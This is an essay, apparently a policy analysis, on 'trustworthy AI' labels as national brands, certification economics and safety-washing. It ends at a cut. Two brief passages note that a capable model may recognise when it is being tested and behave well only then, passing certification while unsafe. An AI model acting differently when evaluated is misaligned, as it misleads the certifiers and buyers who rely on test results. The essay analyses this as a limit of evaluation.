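# Trustworthy AI as a national brand and the incentive for safety-washing

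## Trust labels and why countries want one for AI

Governments and companies use the phrase "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that obeys the law, treats people fairly, protects their data and does what its makers and users intend. The European Union put the phrase at the centre of its AI policy in 2018 and 2019. Malta, Denmark, Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea have built seals, testing schemes or laws around similar ideas, and many companies that sell AI now show certificates to their customers. Most of these efforts have a commercial purpose as well as a protective one. Officials expect buyers to prefer AI they can trust, and they want it to come from their own country.

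Money spent competing on trustworthiness can pay engineers to make a system behave better. It can also pay for paperwork, an auditor's fee and a badge on the website. Buyers have trouble telling the two apart, which is why labels exist and also why they can go wrong.

### Goods whose quality stays hidden

A buyer can judge a shirt before paying and a restaurant meal after eating it, but cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) traces the idea to the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni, who described it in 1973 with repair services as the typical case. A motorist can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. The paper cites a US Department of Transportation survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. One old remedy, based on much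 the same idea as independent certification, is to have someone other than the seller give the advice. Where the law separates doctors from pharmacies, for example, a doctor earns nothing extra by prescribing more drugs.

Free-range eggs are a closer parallel to AI than car repair, because the seller doesn't diagnose what the buyer needs. The eggs taste the same as any others, and the buyer pays for how the hen lived. *Contesting fake news* (2025), a paper on competition between sellers of such products, calls them "label credence goods". *Credence attributes*, an Australian state government guide from Consumer Affairs Victoria, lists dolphin-friendly, fair trade and country of origin alongside free-range.

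AI systems have qualities of all these kinds. *ForgeSystem* (2026), a paper on software that AI agents build to order, divides that software's qualities into those a user can check before adopting it, those that show only in use, and those that stay hard to evaluate even then. Anyone can see whether a chatbot writes fluently, but a job applicant cannot see whether the software that rejected her ranks women below men with the same record. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) divides the hidden qualities further. Bias is a credence attribute, which an organised outsider can detect by collecting many results. How thoroughly the developer tested the system before release is a "Potemkin attribute", which outsiders cannot detect by observation, so a certifier must either get inside the firm or take its word.

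### Who checks, and what

A trust label is a mark, seal or certificate that a maker or checker uses to tell buyers that a product or firm meets a standard they cannot verify themselves. The free-range stamp on an egg box is an example.

The simplest arrangement is self-declaration, where the maker states that its product meets the rules and applies the mark. Most toys sold in Europe carry the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its safety rules, on the manufacturer's own declaration. Cihon and colleagues point out that this creates a conflict of interest, which audits and legal liability can offset. In third-party certification, an independent body checks compliance and issues the certificate. For organic milk, an inspector visits the farm, although the farm usually pays for the visit.

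People can easily mistake a management-system certificate for a judgement on a product. A bakery certified to ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, has satisfied an auditor that it sets procedures, follows them and keeps records, but the auditor has not assessed the bread. The AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and covers how an organisation manages the risks of its AI. A company can be certified to it without any auditor having measured how its model behaves.

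Any certificate covers a particular scope at a particular time, and AI systems change quickly. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written study materials that human experts had checked for a university course, found that students used the "verified" label as a shortcut and that they trusted a tutor they knew, not the model. The study also warns that a label can keep reassuring people after the checking behind it has become cursory, for instance because there is too much material for the checkers or because a model update has changed the output. The researchers did not observe this happening, but there is no obvious reason why a certified commercial model would be exempt from the risk.

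### Safety-washing and false advertising

Safety-washing means gaining a reputation for safety from steps that do little to make a system safer. The term comes from "greenwashing", the same practice applied to a reputation for protecting the environment.

Safety-washing differs from false advertising, where a company says something untrue and a court can compare the statement with the facts. A current example of a false-advertising claim is the suit in which eight US state attorneys general allege that OpenAI deceived consumers about how safe ChatGPT is, particularly for children (Neely 2026, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, summarising an Associated Press report). No court has yet ruled on the claims, but the theory is familiar from consumer law.

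Safety-washing can consist entirely of true statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, gives the example of a firm whose only claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that claim without making the public any better off, so the proposal would have auditors check companies against standards as well as against their own claims. Cihon and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways certification can fail. Either the certificate is wrong because the holder does not meet the criteria, or the holder meets every criterion but the criteria do not achieve the scheme's purpose. Only the first failure closely resembles false advertising, because in the second nobody has lied and so there is nobody to sue.

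A fair objection to the concept of safety-washing is that researchers disagree about what the right safety work for AI is, whereas carbon emissions can be measured. People can therefore use the charge to attack anyone with different priorities. Someone who worries about AI escaping human control may dismiss work on bias as window-dressing, even when the person doing that work is sincerely making AI safer. The accusation needs a test that does not depend on the accuser's priorities.

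### A working test for substance

One such test is whether the spending improves the system's behaviour in conditions the certifier does not test. If it does, it counts as substantive safety work, whatever the motive. The other extreme is spending only on a certifiable feature, meaning something an outside checker can easily record, such as a document, a process or a score on a known test. Plenty of work is both, and the examples below deliberately vary in how much of each they contain.

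A certifier can confirm in minutes that a company has published an ethics policy endorsing fairness and human oversight. But publishing the policy doesn't change how the company's model behaves, so the policy alone fails the test. It can still be useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditors need meaningful claims to audit, and a policy specific enough to be violated gives an auditor or a court something to hold the company to. The benefit then comes from enforcement and any engineering it forces on the company, so the test should be applied to that spending instead.

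It is harder to tell whether a good fairness score on a known dataset reflects a fairer model. Suppose a lender has to show that its model treats men and women alike on a public set of old loan applications. The developer can find and remove the cause of any difference in treatment, in which case the improvement will probably carry over to next year's applicants, or adjust the model until it scores well on that dataset. Both approaches produce the same score, so a certifier who uses the same public dataset every year can't tell them apart. The certifier would need to retest the model on applications the developer has never seen.

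Safety scores can also reflect a model's general capability, an effect that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve general-ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine, into one capability score. (This was the first principal component, the weighted mix of test results along which the models differ most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation.) They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test followed their ranking on capability. MT-Bench, an 80-question conversation test that developers used as a measure of alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability and 79.8% with the amount of computation spent on training. Both figures were higher than the average correlation among the general-ability tests themselves, which was 67.5%.

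A company could therefore have raised its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" only for presenting capability gains as safety gains, which is narrower than the meaning above. The models they studied are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones, but the method would work just as well on them.

*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a summary that the researchers posted, reports that about half of the safety tests tracked general capability closely, but that tests of bias did so much less. A better fairness score is therefore unlikely to come from a bigger model alone, and probably reflects deliberate work on fairness. The score doesn't show whether that work had any effect beyond the test dataset.

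Training meant to make a model less likely to deceive people in untested situations would, if it works, make the model safer, but it is hard to show that it works. A developer can keep some situations out of the training and test the model on those, but a capable model may recognise a test and behave well for that reason. The results would then show only how it behaves when tested. A customer comparing two chatbots will see no difference, and a certifier has nothing it can easily record. The firm that does this work may well earn no label premium, meaning the extra sales, higher prices or market access that a trust label can bring.

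The result of the working test depends on the certifier as well as on the spending. If a certifier drew fresh tests at random from everything a system might meet in use, a firm could hardly do well except by improving the system. A narrow, predictable check leaves a firm many other ways to do well. No one can observe untested conditions directly, so the evidence has to come from accidents, surprise inspections and retests by outsiders. AI labels have very little of this evidence, while older labels have decades of it.

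### How quality became a national brand

Governments care about trust labels because buyers attach reputations to countries as well as to firms. The best-known example is "Made in Germany", which began as a British labelling rule. British manufacturers, including Sheffield's cutlers, complained about cheap German copies with English-looking marks. Parliament then passed the Merchandise Marks Act of 1887, which required foreign goods that might pass for British ones to show where they came from. German products improved, and within a few decades buyers saw the label as a sign of quality.

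The mark recorded where goods were made. Nobody graded them, so buyers judged their quality from their own experience of German knives, tools and machines. Switzerland later wrote its brand into law, and since 2017 a manufacturer may generally call an industrial product Swiss only if at least 60% of its manufacturing cost arises in Switzerland. That share is a good example of a certifiable feature because an accountant can verify it, but it does not measure how well a watch keeps time.

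The comparison is less encouraging for AI than its promoters might hope. Buyers notice when a knife is blunt, so bad German knives would have damaged the German mark. But buyers have to take much of what makes an AI system "trustworthy" on trust, because they can use a biased or deceptive system for years without finding out. Some qualities, such as basic reliability, do show in use, and a country could earn a reputation for those through buyers' experience. For the rest, its reputation would have to come from checks on the systems.

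### The EU's brand

The European Union wanted a brand partly because it was behind in AI investment. According to the European Commission's strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, published in April 2018, private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Europe could not outspend its rivals soon, but it had strict rules, above all its new data protection law. The Commission presented these rules as an asset, writing that the EU's approach to technology "creates a competitive edge".

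By December, the Commission was presenting the idea as European. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) aimed to support "ethical, secure and cutting-edge AI made in Europe", and its annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), stated the ambition of being "a world leader in ethical, trusted AI". According to LINO's *AI 'made in Europe'*, a report on the plan, the Commission's research centre suggested that Europe could offer "AI for society", in contrast to its two main competitors' "AI for profit" and "AI for control".

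The Commission asked a High-Level Expert Group of 52 members to define trustworthy AI. Before the group published its text, IAPP's *EU high level expert group to recommend ethical use of AI* quoted its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, as saying that "Ethics and competitiveness are intertwined." The group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI appeared in April 2019. They say that trustworthy AI has to comply with the law, respect ethical principles and be robust, and that applications should meet seven requirements: human oversight; reliability and resistance to attack; protection of personal data and use of good-quality data; decisions that can be traced and explained; non-discrimination; no harm to society or the environment; and accountability for results, including through audits.

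The guidelines created no legal obligations. They came with an assessment list that developers could use to check their own systems, and the Commission invited companies to try it out from June 2019.

The European Commission stated its commercial aim on the day the EU's AI ethics guidelines were published. Its *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes ethical AI as a way to increase European companies' advantage by "establishing a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". Commission vice-president Andrus Ansip called ethical AI a potential "competitive advantage for Europe", Fortune (2019) reported. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby for small technology firms, had helped to draft the guidelines. Its *AI Ethic Guidelines published* mentions common branding such as "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" as a possible advantage "in global markets".

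Officials hoped trust would increase AI adoption as well as exports and investment, but adoption does not bring the other two. The December plan describes trust as "necessary for societies to accept and use AI". If Europeans come to trust AI in general, though, they may buy more of it from American companies. Exports and investment depend on buyers trusting European AI *more* than the alternatives, which is much harder to achieve.

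The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, criticized the guidelines that week in an article on "ethics washing". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces part of it. He called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. He called their guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. Even readers who find that too strict about language can accept the practical point that a buyer who relies on an AI system is relying on the company behind it, and a badge on the product can draw attention away from the company's conduct.

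Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reported at the time that the Commission had given itself a year to see whether companies followed the voluntary principles or needed regulation. The AI Act followed in 2024, though the EU has since delayed some of its obligations. The Commission still promotes its approach as an economic advantage. Its *AI Act* page says the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally" and credits the wider package with strengthening "uptake, investment and innovation". But a compulsory standard is an odd national brand, because American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU have to meet it too, and once they do, compliance no longer distinguishes European products.

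### Other countries, and what the brand has earned

When Cihon and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, Malta's government had already launched a certification programme for AI systems, while the EU's was still only proposed. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's motto is now "Fostering Trust in Innovative Technologies". In Denmark, business and consumer organisations took the lead. At the time of the survey they were drafting an IT-security certificate with AI criteria, which became the D-seal, a label for companies.

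In 2022, Singapore's government released AI Verify, a testing framework and software kit that companies use to examine their own systems and show customers the results. The United Kingdom is trying to grow an AI assurance industry, in which firms sell checks on other firms' AI, and hopes to export those services. The full title of South Korea's basic AI law, in force since January 2026, refers to both the development of AI and the establishment of trust.

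There is little evidence that any of this has won customers. Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) analysed the market for the Big Data Value Association, an industry body, in *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*. They put the EU's share of global AI activity at 15–17% and write that European strategy assumes compliance can be a market advantage as well as a legal duty, an outcome they call uncertain. They found no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI as a separate market, even though the association promotes trustworthy AI and had reason to publish such figures.

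## The case that competing on trust makes AI safer

Supporters of trust labels explain the missing market figures by arguing that no market for trustworthy AI has formed because buyers cannot yet recognise it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper, makes the fullest recent case for this view. It argues that companies have spent a decade on responsible AI without creating a market that rewards it, and that independent certification could turn such work "from a cost center into a competitive advantage". The European Commission and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had already made similar arguments.

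Put at its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers cannot tell safe AI from unsafe AI, so firms earn little or nothing by making it safe.
2. A label that is expensive for unsafe firms to get lets safe firms prove themselves, and gives the others a reason to improve.
3. When the label carries a country's name, the government has a reason to keep it honest, and trade carries the standard abroad.

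### Why safety goes unrewarded

The idea that sellers aren't paid for quality that buyers can't see comes from the economist George Akerlof, who illustrated it with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Owners know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

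In Akerlof's example, no cars are sold. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. At every other price, too, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than the price.

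In a hypothetical market, ten companies sell hiring software. Five build it carefully, at a cost of 85 per licence, and five cut corners, at a cost of 50. An employer who could tell the difference would pay 100 for careful software and 60 for the rest. Employers can't tell, so they pay the average, 80. The careful companies lose 5 on every licence while the careless ones make 30. If employers could see quality, the careful companies could make up to 15 and the careless ones no more than 10, so building carefully would be more profitable.

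If one careless company reforms on its own, six of the ten products are now good and employers raise their offer from 80 to 84. The company has spent an extra 35 to earn an extra 4, and its nine competitors each get the same 4 for nothing. Akerlof argued more generally that the returns to good quality "accrue mainly to the entire group".

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think this describes AI today, and they find the clearest evidence among investors. In a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The sample is small, and the survey measured investors' beliefs, which may differ from what they would pay for.

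Instead of relying on labels, companies could publish how their systems behave. Economists argue that this should work because the best firm discloses, buyers then suspect the silent ones, the second-best firm discloses to escape suspicion, and so on. It depends on buyers being able to verify the disclosures and noticing when a company stays silent. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that nobody verifies voluntary AI disclosures, and that a company which documents its system's weaknesses gives regulators, litigants and competitors information to use against it. A company can avoid that risk by publishing little.

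Akerlof discussed brand names as another remedy. Customers can punish a known brand for a bad product by not buying from it again. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), prepared for the AI Act, argued that mistrust hurts small firms most because they have no such brand to reassure customers. The survey the Commission cited doesn't support this well, since large firms were, if anything, more worried about public trust. Between 41% and 43% of small and medium-sized firms said that a lack of public trust was no obstacle to using AI, compared with 34% of large ones.

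This step assumes that buyers would pay for safety if they could see it. That is reasonable in Akerlof's market, because the person who buys a bad used car has to drive it. But when biased hiring software rejects an applicant, the applicant bears the harm, so the employer might choose the cheaper product even with perfect information. Buyers who are held responsible for the harm behave differently. The Commission reported that hospitals' reluctance to use uncertified technology had slowed the use of CT scans to diagnose Covid.

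Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that many buyers choose on price, convenience, speed or brand, so they want certification written into procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' due diligence. This is sensible, but it means that governments, insurers and large customers have to create much of the demand that the market was supposed to supply.

### When a label separates safe firms from unsafe ones

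The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (February 2020) suggested a voluntary label for lower-risk AI, with which companies could "signal that their AI-enabled products and services are trustworthy". In the strict sense economists use, a label is a signal only if it is harder for untrustworthy companies to obtain, and many labels fail that condition.

The condition comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see how much education the applicant has. In the paper's example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, and a unit of education costs able workers 0.5 and others 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to people with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Able workers will spend 0.75 on education to earn the extra 1, but others won't, because they would have to spend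 1.5. In this example education teaches workers nothing, and it identifies the able ones only because it costs them less.

For a trust label, call the label premium *p*, the cost of getting the label for a safe firm *s*, and the cost for an unsafe firm *u*. The label separates the two kinds of firm when

*s* < *p* < *u*.

Suppose buyers pay a premium of 10 for certified AI, and certification costs a safe firm 6 and an unsafe firm 14. The unsafe firm pays more because it has to build a special version for the inspector, falsify its records and retake tests it fails. A safe firm gains 4 by certifying and an unsafe firm would lose 4, so only safe firms certify, and buyers can rely on the label.

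Now suppose the certifier publishes its test questions in advance, and the unsafe firm's cost falls to 8. At a premium of 10 it gains 2 by certifying, so every firm certifies. If half the firms are safe, a labelled product has only an even chance of being safe, and buyers who would pay 10 extra for certainty should pay only 5. That doesn't cover the cost for either kind of firm, so some drop the label. The market can settle where all the safe firms and a quarter of the unsafe ones hold it. Four in five labelled products are then safe, the premium is 8, and the unsafe firms that certify break even. Safe firms make 2 instead of 4 because of the looser check, even though they would have passed the strict one.

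This erosion depends on buyers finding out which firms are unsafe. In Spence's model, employers learn how good each worker is after hiring them and adjust what they offer the next applicants. Buyers of a credence good may never learn its quality, in which case the premium can stay at 10 and unsafe firms can keep collecting it.

A useless label can survive even when buyers know it is useless. Suppose the label costs each firm 3, and buyers assume that any product without it is unsafe, so they pay 5 more for an average labelled product than for an unlabelled one. Every firm buys the label, because dropping it would save 3 and lose 5. Spence found the same pattern in hiring, where job requirements can persist even though they "convey no information".

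Some good firms may also choose not to get a label. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who differ in how well they can judge applicants directly. In the model, some able workers skip the extra education and take jobs with the better-informed employers. Similarly, a careful AI company whose customers run their own tests might not bother to certify, so buyers would be wrong to treat every unlabelled product as unsafe.

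### From sorting firms to improving them

So far, no firm in these examples has made its product safer. The label has moved sales towards firms that were already safe, which is useful, but the argument is that competing on trust makes AI itself safer. Spence recognised this gap. In his example, raising the education requirement improves the sorting "not one bit" and only uses up resources.

For a label to make AI safer, an unsafe firm has to find it cheaper to become safe than to fake it. Suppose the firm can fix its system for 3 and then certify honestly for 6, a total of 9. With the premium at 10, its choices look like this:

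| What the unsafe firm does | Gain under the strict check | Gain under the loose check |
|---|---|---|
| Goes without the label | 0 | 0 |
| Fakes its way to the label | −4 | 2 |
| Becomes safe and certifies | 1 | 1 |

For the same premium, the firm improves its product if the check is strict and fakes safety if the check is loose. Improving would still be profitable under the loose check, but faking is more profitable.

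Monitoring and fines can also make faking expensive when the entry test isn't strict. Under the voluntary label that the Commission considered in 2021, companies would have assessed themselves at the start. National authorities would then have monitored them, with power to suspend the label and impose fines. If faking the entry check costs 8, and a firm that does so has a one-in-five chance of a fine of 30, the expected cost of faking is 14 again. That cost falls back towards 8 if the authorities rarely inspect anyone. The Commission instead proposed binding rules for high-risk systems.

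If every firm responds by becoming safe, the label stops distinguishing between them. Spence made a similar point about education: if it raises productivity enough for its cost, everyone invests in it and it may stop working as a signal. For a safety label this would be a success. But the number of certificates would be just as high if every firm had faked its safety, so someone has to test the products to tell the two cases apart.

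NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a chapter of its report on AI accountability, said that voluntary certification could "promote competition around trustworthy AI" if it were "sufficiently rigorous and independent". It was more cautious about compulsory certification before release, because of the concern that this would protect established companies from new ones. Another chapter, *Market Development* (2024), offered Energy Star, the US label for energy-efficient products, and LEED, a certificate for green buildings, as models. It also warned that a new scheme would struggle to gain legitimacy.

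LEED awards four grades, from "certified" to "platinum", and there is a good theoretical reason for AI labels to have grades too. Spence showed that signalling can fail if the signal is available only in large steps. In his example, one unit of education is so easy to get that less able workers would get it too, and three units are not worth it even for able workers. If workers can't choose an amount in between, education doesn't distinguish the able ones from the rest. A pass-or-fail AI label could fail in the same way, by being either so easy that everyone gets it or so demanding that nobody tries.

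Papakonstantinou and colleagues also propose grades. Their lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence that the system, once in use, benefits the people it affects. They reviewed ten existing instruments, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none required such evidence. On Spence's reasoning, buyers would learn little from the lowest tier, because careless companies can assemble most of the same documents. The upper tiers would have to separate careful companies from careless ones, but by the paper's own account the measurements for those tiers are the least developed.

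This step assumes that certifiers can always make faking safety more expensive than improving it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest case is a system that recognises when it is being tested. Such a system might be unsafe and still pass at no extra cost to its developer, who might not know it was unsafe. The researchers propose continuing to evaluate systems after release, as aviation and medicine do, but acknowledge that AI has little of the infrastructure for this. Even where tests work, a company may move effort from areas they don't cover to areas they do.

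### Why a government would guard the label

A company that fails under a shared national label bears only part of the damage. Suppose 50 companies each have export sales of 100 under a country's AI mark, and a scandal at one of them cuts everyone's sales by a tenth. The country loses 500 and the company at fault loses 10, apart from the harm to its own name. If preventing the scandal would have cost 50, the company had little reason to pay for it, but the government had good reason to require it. The spillover that discouraged the lone reformer in the hiring-software market therefore gives whoever is responsible for the whole group a reason to inspect.

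Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI made a similar point in their *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, warning that accidents and misuse "would risk undermining the trust necessary for this industry to flourish". Governments have acted on such concerns about simpler products. Akerlof cited India, where about 85% of exports came under some form of quality control after a 1963 law on export inspection. He offered this as a sign of how widely quality varied in poorer countries, though, and had no evidence on whether the inspections improved the goods.

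The European version of this hope appears in EESC's *Apply AI Strategy*, an account of a debate at the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, told the committee that "Europe's strength is reliability" and named Airbus aircraft and ASML's chipmaking machines as models for AI. Buyers of those products, like buyers of German knives, soon notice when one fails, but they would not soon notice many of the failures that make AI untrustworthy.

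A government will therefore guard its label only if it expects to suffer for the failures it misses, and a failure that stays hidden doesn't hurt the brand. Suppose a public failure costs the country 500 in lost sales, and one hidden failure in ten becomes public. Ignoring a hidden failure then costs an expected 50, while an inspector who finds and publishes it could cost the country the full 500. Buyers might take the finding as proof that somebody checks, but a ministry that promotes its AI industry can't count on that. So owning the brand gives a government a good reason to check products before they go on sale, when it can have faults corrected quietly. It has a weaker reason to look for failures afterwards, even though doing so would show how systems behave in conditions that nobody tested in advance.

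### How strict rules spread through trade

Supporters also argue that strict countries need not lose business to lax ones. The political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers built cars to meet them because they wanted to sell there. Other states could adopt California's limits, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standard towards them. German carmakers, who already made cleaner cars for the American market, then had reason to support strict limits in Europe, where several of their competitors were less prepared. Companies that have paid to meet a strict rule often want their competitors to have to meet it too.

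The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European counterpart the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Companies may follow EU rules worldwide, even where no government requires it, because running one version of a product is cheaper than running several. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the law's main individual rights to its customers everywhere. Bradford argued that this happens when a market is too big to abandon, its regulators are able and willing to enforce strict rules, the consumers they protect can't easily move elsewhere, and companies can't cheaply split the product by region.

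However, the Commission's 2021 assessment warned that, without common rules, AI companies might move to the EU country with the lightest regulation and sell to the whole EU from there. Rules that apply wherever a product is sold prevent this, because a company can't avoid them by moving its head office. The White Paper had proposed this approach, with requirements binding every company selling AI in the EU, wherever it is based.

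For AI, the doubtful condition is whether companies can sell different versions in different markets. Training a large model is expensive, so a developer who has to change the model to satisfy European rules has good reason to sell the changed model everywhere. But documents, warnings and settings are cheap to vary by country. Companies can also hold a product back. In the EU in 2024, Apple delayed several AI features and Meta withheld a model that could process images, both citing European regulation. Trade should therefore spread requirements that change the model more readily than those a company can meet with separate paperwork for Europe.

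In a market report available from the German research centre DFKI, Byrne and colleagues expect European firms to gain a "first-mover" advantage from early experience of the AI Act. That advantage shrinks as foreign companies catch up with the standard. A government that mainly wants safer AI will welcome this, because the standard improves safety most when everyone meets it, but one that mainly wants exports has a reason to favour requirements that its own companies find easiest to meet, whether or not those requirements make AI much safer.

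## The case that competing on trust produces certificates instead of safety

A company can honestly earn a trust label and the higher price it brings, and still end up selling a less safe product. Critics worry about a firm that passes every test fairly because it has moved its best engineers onto whatever the certifier records, and away from problems that no certificate covers. Supporters of trust labels see faking as the main danger and strict tests as the cure, but strict tests don't prevent this shift. The critics also doubt that the tests will be strict, since the firm usually pays its certifier and the governments behind a shared mark can leave the policing to each other.

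### How certifiable work crowds out other work

Schools have the same problem when they tie teachers' pay to pupils' standardised test scores. Teachers may work harder, or they may neglect writing and creative thinking to drill what the tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, started from the dispute over such pay. Incentive pay makes people work harder, but it also steers them towards the tasks that earn it. So the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the same person's time. Sometimes the best contract is a flat wage, even if the employer can measure part of the work perfectly.

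They thought this explained an oddity in building contracts. Commercial contracts often include incentives for finishing on time, while contracts for home remodelling rarely do, although delays can badly disrupt a household. Commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality. A homeowner can't, and a builder with a bonus for speed would skimp on whatever the homeowner is unable to check. (They conceded that home contracts may lack the clause simply because owners keep changing the design.)

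A small model shows how this could work for a firm that sells AI. The firm divides its effort between certifiable work, *m*, such as documents, and substantive safety work, *s*. (In the signalling condition earlier, *s* was a cost; here it is an amount of effort.) Each unit of certifiable work earns *p* through the label. Each unit of safety work earns *q* with no label at all, because it prevents accidents, lawsuits and damage to the firm's name. The firm's profit is

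*p·m* + *q·s* − ½(*m*² + *s*²) − *γ·m·s*

Because of the squared terms, each additional unit of either kind of work costs more than the one before. The number *γ* (gamma) measures how much the two kinds of work interfere with each other. If the same few engineers have to do both before the same launch date, *γ* is positive, and each unit of certifiable work makes the next unit of safety work more expensive. If one kind of work makes the other easier, *γ* is negative.

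The firm keeps adding certifiable work until the last unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when *p* = *m* + *γs*. For safety work the condition is *q* = *s* + *γm*. Solving the two equations together gives

*s* = (*q* − *γp*) / (1 − *γ*²)

*m* = (*p* − *γq*) / (1 − *γ*²)

In the formula for *s*, the label's reward *p* has a minus sign in front of it whenever *γ* is positive. Paying more for certificates then buys less safety work. With *q* fixed at 4, the numbers come out like this:

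| Label's reward (*p*) | Certifiable work, *γ* = 0.5 | Safety work, *γ* = 0.5 | Certifiable work, *γ* = −0.5 | Safety work, *γ* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 10.67 | 9.33 |

When the two kinds of work compete, the firm doesn't seek certificates for a reward of up to 2. Above that it certifies more and more, and at a reward of 6 it has cut its safety work by two-thirds. Nobody has lied to a certifier or failed a test, and an outsider who counted certificates would see what looks like steady improvement.

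When the two kinds support each other, the same label increases safety work at every step. This is plausible for some requirements. For example, a firm that has to log every incident for an auditor also gives its engineers a list of recurring faults to fix. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly concluded that the case for rewarding teachers for test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking skills.

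Supporters of labels can reasonably reply that certifiable work is seldom worthless, even when it competes with safety work. Suppose each unit of certifiable work adds a fraction *w* of the safety that a unit of safety work adds. Total safety is then *s* + *w·m*, and a higher label reward increases it whenever *w* is greater than *γ*. With *γ* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.75, raising the reward from 2 to 6 increases total safety from 4 to 5.33. With *w* at 0.25, the same increase lowers it from 4 to 2.67. The dispute about diverted effort therefore depends on whether the things a certifier checks add more safety than they displace, which could easily differ between two clauses of the same standard.

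Another reply is that a firm can hire compliance staff without taking time from its engineers, which puts *γ* near zero. The label is then at worst a waste of money. I find this convincing for paperwork at a large company, but less so for work that needs rare skills.

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most advanced systems.

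### What safety earns without a label

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer whose language model is used by several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to pay for safer behaviour. In the model, competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit, partly because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals.

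The developer may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full value that safety provides to everyone downstream. That weakens *q* for the company whose decisions reach the most people. Tsoy also analyzes only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. *q* is weaker still for hidden faults, since a firm loses nothing from bias that nobody detects.

A label can itself raise or lower *q*. A certified firm has more reason to avoid a scandal because it could lose its premium. But if customers and courts accept the certificate as proof that the firm took care, an accident costs it less. In the example with *γ* at 0.5 and the label's reward at 6, a fall in *q* from 4 to 3 ends safety work. A rise in *q* from 4 to 6, perhaps through stricter liability, returns safety work to 4, its level before the label carried a reward.

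Economists disagree about whether weak safety rules can backfire in a similar way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts the developer's AI. In its model, a low safety minimum that binds only the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no rule. Tsoy instead finds that minimum standards raise safety investment, although strict ones cut profits and may slow adoption. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified costs and its lack of competition and bargaining. The diverted-effort model above has equally simple costs, so its numbers illustrate the direction of the effect but don't estimate its size.

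A school board that sees creative thinking suffer can cut the bonus for test scores. No single body can cut the premium for a trust label, because it comes from thousands of buyers who each see only the certificate. Governments control part of the premium through procurement, and could stop rewarding compliance with requirements that displace more safety work than they add. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly concludes that, in training AI systems, it is sometimes better not to reward an easily measured outcome if other important outcomes can't be rewarded.

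### When the applicant pays the certifier

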